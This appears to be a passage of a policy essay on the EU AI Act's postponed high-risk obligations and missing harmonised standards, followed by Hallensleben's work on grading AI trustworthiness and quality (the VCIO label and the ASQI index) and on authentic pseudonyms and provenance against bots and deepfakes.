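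They argued that a significant delay without a compelling rationale would prolong legal uncertainty for European AI companies and hollow out one of the EU's most ambitious laws. They said it would also look like surrender to the United States government, which had reportedly asked the EU to stop enforcement, and confirm the criticism that the EU drafts laws well but implements them poorly. Instead of a delay, they proposed a single package of compliance help for smaller firms, possibly a central agency to enforce digital laws, and an industrial strategy for European digital infrastructure.

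The argument about uncertainty matters most for companies, and it supports both moving the date and keeping it. A company that expects the date to move does not know when to invest in compliance, but a fixed date without standards leaves it unsure what to invest in. The compliance package might have helped small firms somewhat, but none of the three proposals would have produced a standard any sooner.

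The business argument for waiting is based on this second kind of uncertainty. If the obligations had applied in August 2026, a maker of hiring software would have had to comply without standards and might have had to redo the work once they were published. A large company can absorb that cost more easily than a start-up.

In April 2025 a Commission spokesperson told Kroet (2025) that the Commission might offer "alternative solutions" if standards were late. On 19 November it proposed instead to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The delays went beyond standards. According to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*, the Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and several member states had not yet named their enforcement authorities.

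### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Parliament and the Council largely accepted this case. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, they explain that delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the old date risked a significant increase in costs. They therefore postponed the obligations for Annex III uses by sixteen months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

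The sixteen-month delay for Annex III is longer than the "few" months Zenner and Hallensleben had in mind, but it is not the open-ended suspension they feared, because the new dates are fixed and the rest of the Act went ahead. They never said how long a delay they would tolerate, so neither side can claim that the law followed their advice. Hallensleben's own timeline supports a delay of about a few months, since companies could perhaps have managed with a date in early 2027 if the drafts had matured by mid-2026. But the drafts did not, and by December 2026 a postponement of only a few months would have run out, or nearly so, with one standard cited.

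His worry about uncertainty turned out to be justified. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Until then, cautious companies had to prepare for obligations they had good reason to think would not apply.

Fixed dates have an advantage over the Commission's proposal because, if the obligations start only when the standards exist, anyone who wants to delay the obligations has a reason to delay the standards. Hallensleben had already complained of participants who put their own interests first. But the law will now apply on the set dates even if the standards are late again. The legislators asked the Commission to have support in place "in due time", but the recital does not make the dates depend on that support.

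The delay may also last longer than sixteen months for some of the people the Act is meant to protect. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant rules apply, a grace period lets it keep selling the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay in use, unchanged, for years. Any significant change brings in the full requirements, so the effect of the grace period depends on how often providers redesign their systems.

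### EN 18286 and the standards still missing

EN 18286:2026, the only standard cited so far, gives companies a finished description of a quality management system, which consists of documented procedures for how a provider designs, tests, changes and monitors its AI.

The presumption of conformity has little practical use for a provider of hiring software that follows the standard until December 2027, when the obligation starts to apply. The more immediate benefit is that the provider has almost fourteen months from the standard's citation in October 2026 to build a system from a known text. A small provider may need less of the standard, because the Omnibus extended a simplified form of quality management from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized enterprises.

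The standard covers how the company works, while most of the Act's other requirements concern the software. The provider can show that it has a procedure for testing for bias, but no cited standard describes an adequate test or adequate training data. Even Article 17 depends partly on a standard that the committee has only drafted, because the quality management system must include risk management.

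The table combines the latest information from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July overview from Luxembourg, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the iTeh catalogue and Digital Policy Alert.

| Requirement | Document | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | German enquiry closed on 11 November 2026 |
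| Datasets and bias (Article 10) | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Submitted to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Under development in July 2026 |
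| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | prEN 18285 | Under development in July 2026 |

Article 15 also covers accuracy and robustness. There was a separate draft on these in December 2025, but the Luxembourg overview of the committee's major projects does not list one. The overview does include a draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision, but that would not help a provider whose software reads CVs.

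The risk management standard, at least, will therefore miss the target of the fourth quarter of 2026. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the standard's publication date as 30 March 2027, but the same catalogue once gave 31 January 2027 for EN 18286, which appeared half a year earlier than that. The history of EN 18286 is probably a better guide. The Commission cited that standard just under nine months after its enquiry ended. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard around August 2027, four months before the obligations apply to hiring software. The drafts on datasets and bias were well behind the risk management draft at the end of 2025, and could easily miss the new date for those obligations.

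### The proposal to speed up standard-setting

The Commission's general reform, proposed in October 2026, aims for standards to take four years on average. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission would set clearer deadlines, allow wider use of outside technical specifications and let other standards organisations contribute. Companies could also use interim results to support claims of conformity. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), issued on 3 December with two other business associations, welcomes the objectives but calls for stronger representation of smaller firms.

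Using interim results might have helped with the AI Act, since a provider could have worked from a fairly stable draft without waiting for the last rounds of comments. Clearer deadlines would have helped less, because the Commission had already set two for the AI standards, and it was still unclear how to read the Act and there were still too few experts.

Meeting the four-year target would not have been enough to keep to the original timetable either. EN 18286 took less than four years, but a standard that took exactly four years from the request would arrive in May 2027, nine months after the Act's obligations for hiring software were first due to apply.

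## How to measure trustworthiness in AI systems and establish trust online

Hallensleben was working on ways to grade AI systems before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In 2020 VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, led the AI Ethics Impact Group, whose experts came from fields ranging from computer science to philosophy. Hallensleben is the first listed author of the group's paper, *From Principles to Practice* (2020). Well over a hundred sets of AI ethics guidelines already existed, and nearly all called for principles such as privacy, fairness and transparency. The paper begins by criticizing these principles as too vague for anyone to check whether a company followed them.

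### From a value to a grade

The group's method, the VCIO model, has four levels. A value, such as transparency, is a general concern. Criteria define what counts as fulfilling it. Indicators are questions that help an assessor judge whether a system meets a criterion, and observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst.

For transparency the group proposed three criteria and twelve indicators. Three of the indicators belong to the criterion "disclosure of origin of data sets", and in shortened form they look like this:

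| Indicator | Best answer | Intermediate answers | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the provider document where the data came from? | Full logging and version control | Logging through an intermediary, such as the data supplier | No logging |
| Is it clear which data the system uses for each purpose? | Yes, in individual cases | Only in general terms, or only in a summary | No |
| Does the provider disclose the characteristics of the training data? | Yes, in comprehensive data sheets | Yes, but with gaps | No |

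Suppose the maker of a hiring tool logs all its data, explains in general terms how the tool uses the data, and publishes data sheets with gaps. The group did not set a letter for each answer, but these might earn an A, a B and a D. Averaging them, as schools do with marks, would give the tool a B. Water inspectors instead set minimum requirements, so a bad phosphate level means a bad rating however good the salt level is. If the transparency grade could be no higher than the lowest indicator, the tool would get a D, even with top marks on the other nine indicators.

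The AI Ethics Impact Group recommended minimum requirements because a good result on one indicator often cannot make up for a bad one on another. For example, checking a system for bias is useless if the company does nothing about what it finds. With minimum requirements, however, a provider stuck at D on one indicator has little reason to improve the others. The group suggested adding a plus sign to the grade to reward such improvements.

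The grades appear on a label modelled on the one for energy efficiency, with a letter from A to G for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability.

The group acknowledged that none of this turns ethics into a calculation. People have to negotiate at every level because they can't deduce the criteria from the value or the indicators from the criteria. In the group's example, people who drink from a lake want less phosphate in it than people who fish there, so the same measurement can mean good or bad water quality.

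### Matching grades to risks

The label describes a system regardless of its use. Software that predicts whether an offender will reoffend gets the same grades whether it is used in parole hearings or to plan support after prison. To decide which grades a use requires, the group adopted a risk matrix by the computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig. One axis is the intensity of the potential harm. The other is how much people depend on the decision, which is determined by whether a human reviews it and whether the people affected can switch to another system or challenge the result.

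The matrix has five classes. Class 0 needs no rating, and the group expected most AI systems to fall into it. Class 4 covers applications that should not use AI at all, including autonomous weapons. The requirements increase from class 1 to class 3, and a regulator could, for example, require at least a B for every value in class 2. The same recommendation algorithm would have to meet few requirements when it picks clothing advertisements but many when it controls access to medicines.

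The group refused to measure harm by multiplying damage by probability, because that would equate the risk of going out without an umbrella before a storm with that of a nuclear accident. Hallensleben has since used the same multiplication to explain the product-safety concept of risk behind the AI Act, so his later account of risk is narrower than the one he helped write in 2020.

In *Operationalising Trust*, a summer school talk, Hallensleben (2023) said that what is good enough for a given application is "a political decision, taken differently in every jurisdiction". This makes the method easier to defend against the charge that engineers are legislating, but doesn't fully answer it, because whoever chooses the indicators decides what a regulator can demand.

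### What VDE SPEC 90012 changed

In April 2022 VDE turned the model into a specification, VDE SPEC 90012, with Hallensleben as project lead. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) gives every indicator up to seven levels, where A scores 0 and G scores 6. The assessor averages the indicators to grade each criterion, then averages the criteria to grade the value, rounding each time.

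The specification therefore uses the averaging that the 2020 group had advised against. It limits the drawbacks of averaging with "anchor" indicators. If a system scores G on a negative anchor, the whole criterion gets a G. If it scores A on a positive anchor and fails no negative anchor, the criterion gets an A regardless of the other indicators. Hallensleben gave the origin of the data as an example of a negative anchor, since nobody can assess undocumented data.

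The specification has no anchors at the next level up, where the criteria combine into a value, and this matters most for fairness. Environmental sustainability is no longer a separate value but part of fairness, which now has three criteria: fairness during development, working and supply chain conditions, and ecological development. A hiring tool with a G on the first and an A on the other two would score (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2, a C. An employer reading the label would see a middling grade for fairness even though the tool's maker had done nothing to prevent discrimination.

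The specification leaves it to companies, users and governments to set minimum levels. It also falls short of a standard as Hallensleben defines one. VDE published no draft for comment, and its rules for such documents do not require all potential stakeholders to take part. Of the 17 experts in the project group, ten came from BASF, Siemens, SAP and the testing company TÜV Süd. The others came from universities, a Steinbeis institute and the think tank iRights.Lab, and none represented a consumer organisation or a trade union. If legitimacy comes from a consensus of everyone affected, the specification has little legitimacy. VDE still presents it as part of its work on trustworthy AI.

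### The AI Trust Alliance

Hallensleben planned for an organisation called the AI Trust Alliance to run the label. Under the 2023 design, a company would join, sign a licence agreement and register its product. The company would then either declare that the product met the VDE specification or hire an approved institution to audit it. Products that qualified would carry the label and appear in a database. The plan grew out of a cooperation between Germany and France announced in October 2022.

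In July 2023 Hallensleben marked the alliance as "under construction", and in January 2026 his slides in Nicosia still showed only "current stakeholders in the discussions". By then he had widened its scope from trustworthiness to quality and placed it beyond the AI Act and its voluntary codes of conduct, at the competitiveness end of a scale that starts with compliance. Progress has been slow, given that the scheme's rating method was ready in April 2022. Under the 2023 design, many labelled products were also expected to conform to the AI Act, through harmonised standards or common specifications. For now that could work only for quality management.

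### From trustworthiness to quality

Hallensleben (2025) sets out his current proposal in *AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI)*, starting with the buyer. He imagines a car dealer who answers every question about speed, safety and running costs by insisting that the car is wonderful and meets all the regulations. He argues that nobody would buy a car on those terms, but companies buy AI that way. They have few agreed measures for comparing two products or for deciding when their own engineers can stop testing and launch. Existing measures usually describe the underlying model rather than the whole product.

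In this picture the law matters less than in his work for JTC 21. His January 2026 slides describe compliance as "the expected baseline" and not as a feature of quality. They list six considerations for a quality standard:

1. It covers a cluster of similar uses, such as fraud detection or customer support.
2. Business, governance and technical staff can all understand its terms.
3. It has about two dozen indicators. A single number would lump too much together, and a hundred would confuse people.
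4. Each indicator has a handful of levels instead of a pass or fail.
5. Technical tests, preferably automated, can measure most of it, in place of "reams of documentation".
6. It fits existing rules and standards, including the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001.

The first consideration reverses the 2020 approach. The old label gave a system one set of grades for every use and left context to the risk matrix, whereas a quality index builds context into the measurements. This is better because "reliable" means something different for a chatbot and for a drone that has to land. The drawbacks are that somebody has to write and maintain a separate index for each cluster of uses, and consumers can no longer compare products at a glance.

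The fifth consideration is a bigger break from the transparency indicators of 2020, most of which measure whether somebody documented, disclosed or evaluated something. A company with a good compliance department can satisfy many of these without improving its product. The AI Ethics Impact Group itself warned that looking only at processes invites "fig leaf behaviour", and Hallensleben makes a similar point about standards that prescribe a process instead of an outcome.

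Resaro, the AI testing company that employs him, is building such indices in its AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI) project. Resaro uses five levels per indicator and has released a trial version for chatbots. The software that runs the tests is open source, so other organisations can use it to build their own indices. According to ASQI Engineer's *ASQI quality checks for AI systems*, the software's documentation, the software can run existing test packages such as Garak, which probes language models for security weaknesses, and LLMPerf, which measures how fast they respond. Another package simulates conversations with a chatbot. Score cards then convert the results into levels. An indicator for resistance to manipulation, for instance, could convert the share of attacks that succeed into one of five levels that a purchasing manager can read.

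Resaro and its competitors stand to gain if buyers start to demand measured quality. Hallensleben has called ASQI "a first step towards standards". CEN-CENELEC reported that in his Shanghai speech of July 2026 he described measurable quality, testing methods and quality indicators as the next phase of standardisation. His hopes for the field therefore align with his employer's product. This overlap is easier to accept because ASQI is open source, so outsiders can inspect the tests and propose different ones.

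### Grading fairness and fundamental rights

Fairness is hard to grade even with perfect data. Suppose a hiring tool assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 are suitable in the first group and 20 in the second. In both groups, it selects 80 per cent of the suitable applicants and 10 per cent of the unsuitable ones.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants selected | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
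| Unsuitable applicants selected | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Total selected | 45 | 24 |
| Share of those selected who are suitable | 89% | 67% |

The tool might deserve an A for having similar error rates for both groups, but it selects almost twice as many people from the first group. Greater accuracy would not resolve this conflict, since a perfect tool would still select 50 people from one group and 20 from the other. The figures for who is "suitable" may also come from unfair past decisions.

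A test can measure each of these quantities precisely, but somebody has to decide which of them counts as fairness. The VCIO model at least makes that decision visible through the choice of criteria and indicators. Anyone designing a quality index would have to make the same decision, and would need to include an indicator for each definition of fairness that matters or explain why one was left out.

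Automated tests cannot check whether some rights are protected. The 2020 indicators for accountability include whether there is an ombudsperson and whether money is available to compensate people. An assessor can check both, but no software test can establish whether a rejected applicant gets a fair hearing. Hallensleben allows for this by asking only that quality be measurable "to a large extent" through technical tests. The risk is that buyers will pay more attention to the indicators with numbers.

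In *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, written with the non-profit Partnership on AI, Resaro concedes that principles such as fairness, reliability and robustness "remain largely unverifiable in any given deployment". The company says ASQI will help to solve this problem. That seems realistic for reliability and robustness, but ASQI can help with fairness only if people first agree on what to verify.

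### Thresholds and hidden trade-offs

In the 2020 scheme, regulators could set the minimum grades, whereas in the new one the buyer mostly sets them by choosing a level for each indicator. Hallensleben wants the scale to include a very low level for buyers who "don't really worry about this indicator". That makes sense for the speed of a chatbot, but less sense when a poor result harms someone other than the buyer. An employer buying hiring software, for example, may not worry much about the applicants it wrongly rejects. The index is meant to give business, governance and technical teams a shared language, but these teams all work for organisations that build or buy AI, so the applicants are not included.

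He would presumably answer that the law protects the applicants and the index supplements it. But until the obligations for hiring software apply and the missing standards exist, a buyer who treats compliance as the baseline has no agreed way to check that a product complies.

Rating an AI system on two dozen indicators hides fewer trade-offs than giving it a single letter grade. If a system becomes more transparent by revealing personal data, separate grades for transparency and privacy will show the conflict. The AI Ethics Impact Group left such conflicts to regulators and users, who have to rank the values for their own purposes. A trade-off within a single indicator is harder to spot. A chatbot that answers well in German and badly in Turkish could reach a high level for accuracy if most of the test questions are in German. Reporting the result for the worst-served group as well as the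 average would reveal this, but would make the index longer.

### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

One difficulty that Resaro lists is a "systematic divergence" between how systems perform on benchmarks and in deployment. This can happen because simulated customers ask the questions that the testers thought of, while real customers may be angry, vague or seeking a refund they are not owed. The provider may also replace the underlying model a month after the test.

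Testing the whole product for a particular use, as Hallensleben proposes, should narrow this gap but cannot close it, so a grade needs an expiry date or a way to update it. Under one of the VDE specification's reliability indicators, a system earns an A for continuous monitoring across all the conditions in which it is meant to operate, an F for occasional testing and a G for neither. A buyer could ask for a quality index before the purchase and monitoring afterwards. To find out whether the index has predictive value, someone, preferably a person who does not sell the tests, would have to compare the levels that products achieved in tests with their error and complaint rates a year later.

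### Fakes and the limits of detection

Hallensleben wants a quality index for deepfake detection, among other uses, but he expects measurement to work poorly there. Hallensleben (2022), in *Trust in the European digital space in the age of automated bots*, which he edited for the EU-funded project StandICT.eu, calls detecting fakes and bots an "unwinnable arms race". The techniques that train a detector to spot flaws in fakes also train a generator to avoid them. A detector that reaches the index's top level on last year's fakes may therefore fail on newer ones.

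The working group behind the report had similar doubts about the other usual remedies. Fact-checking takes too much labour to keep up with automated production. Education shifts the burden to people who lack the time, and sometimes the will, to check their sources. The group wanted to keep all these measures, but only in a supporting role. In 2022 it noted that bots still struggled with longer conversations and expected them to improve, which they have.

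The alternative to judging whether content looks real is to ask who is speaking. The report considers three philosophical accounts of trust. In the first, people trust someone because of evidence such as a track record. In the second, they trust for moral reasons, and in the third, both sides value trustworthiness as a virtue. The group concluded that all three require some way of recognising the other party over time, though not necessarily by name.

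### One person, one pseudonym

The group rejected a general duty to use real names online, because it would endanger whistleblowers and harm privacy and civil liberties. It proposed "authentic pseudonyms" with three properties:

- Each one belongs to a real human being, but nobody can trace it to a particular person.
- A person can have only one on any given platform.
- Nobody can tell that two pseudonyms on different platforms belong to the same person.

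Since 2011, German identity cards have been able to generate a token when a user registers with a platform, using data specific to the card and to the platform. The same card always gives the same platform the same token, so the user cannot open a second account, but the platform cannot identify the user from the token. The group also considered digital wallets, and accounts with companies like Apple and Google combined with a trusted intermediary. It thought the commercial option was convenient but in conflict with European data protection and digital sovereignty.

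A bot operator would then need a real person for every account, which would make large bot networks expensive. Blocking would also work better, since someone banned for calling for violence could not return under a new name.

There are several objections, and Hallensleben and his colleagues list some of them as open questions. They ask how people could recover a compromised pseudonym, how to include people without official records, and what to do about disinformation that real people spread. Others follow from the design:

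- An authentic pseudonym proves that a person owns the account, not that the person wrote the post. One user can publish machine-written text all day, and others may rent out their accounts. Limits on posting would help, but the platform would have to impose them on everybody.
- Effective blocking makes mistakes more serious, because a user whom a platform bans by error has no second chance without an appeal.
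- With the identity card, users have to trust the issuer. In an authoritarian country that is the government, which could deny a pseudonym to the dissidents whom the scheme is supposed to protect.

The proposal therefore seems most convincing for uses where the number of people taking part matters more than who wrote the text, such as product reviews, petitions and public consultations. The group suggested pilot projects for all three.

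### Digital identity and provenance in 2026

Regulation (EU) 2024/1183 requires member states to offer a European Digital Identity Wallet, an app for storing and presenting verified personal data, by the end of 2026. Users can generate pseudonyms with it and prove single facts, such as being over 18, without revealing other personal data. But the regulation does not limit a person to one pseudonym per platform, so the wallet protects privacy without ensuring "one person, one voice".

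The report says less about provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from. It recommends standards for connecting information to its source but does not specify a method. Content Credentials, an industry format, already does this by attaching a signed history to an image or video. The AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way, and the Commission's second code of practice covers this requirement.

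Both methods work best when people cooperate. A newspaper can sign its photographs, and a large AI company can mark its images, but someone spreading fakes can use a model that adds no mark or take a screenshot that lacks the signed history. A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that an image is real or fake. A valid signature still lets readers check that an image came from a source they already have reason to trust, and this use of provenance fits Hallensleben's argument best.
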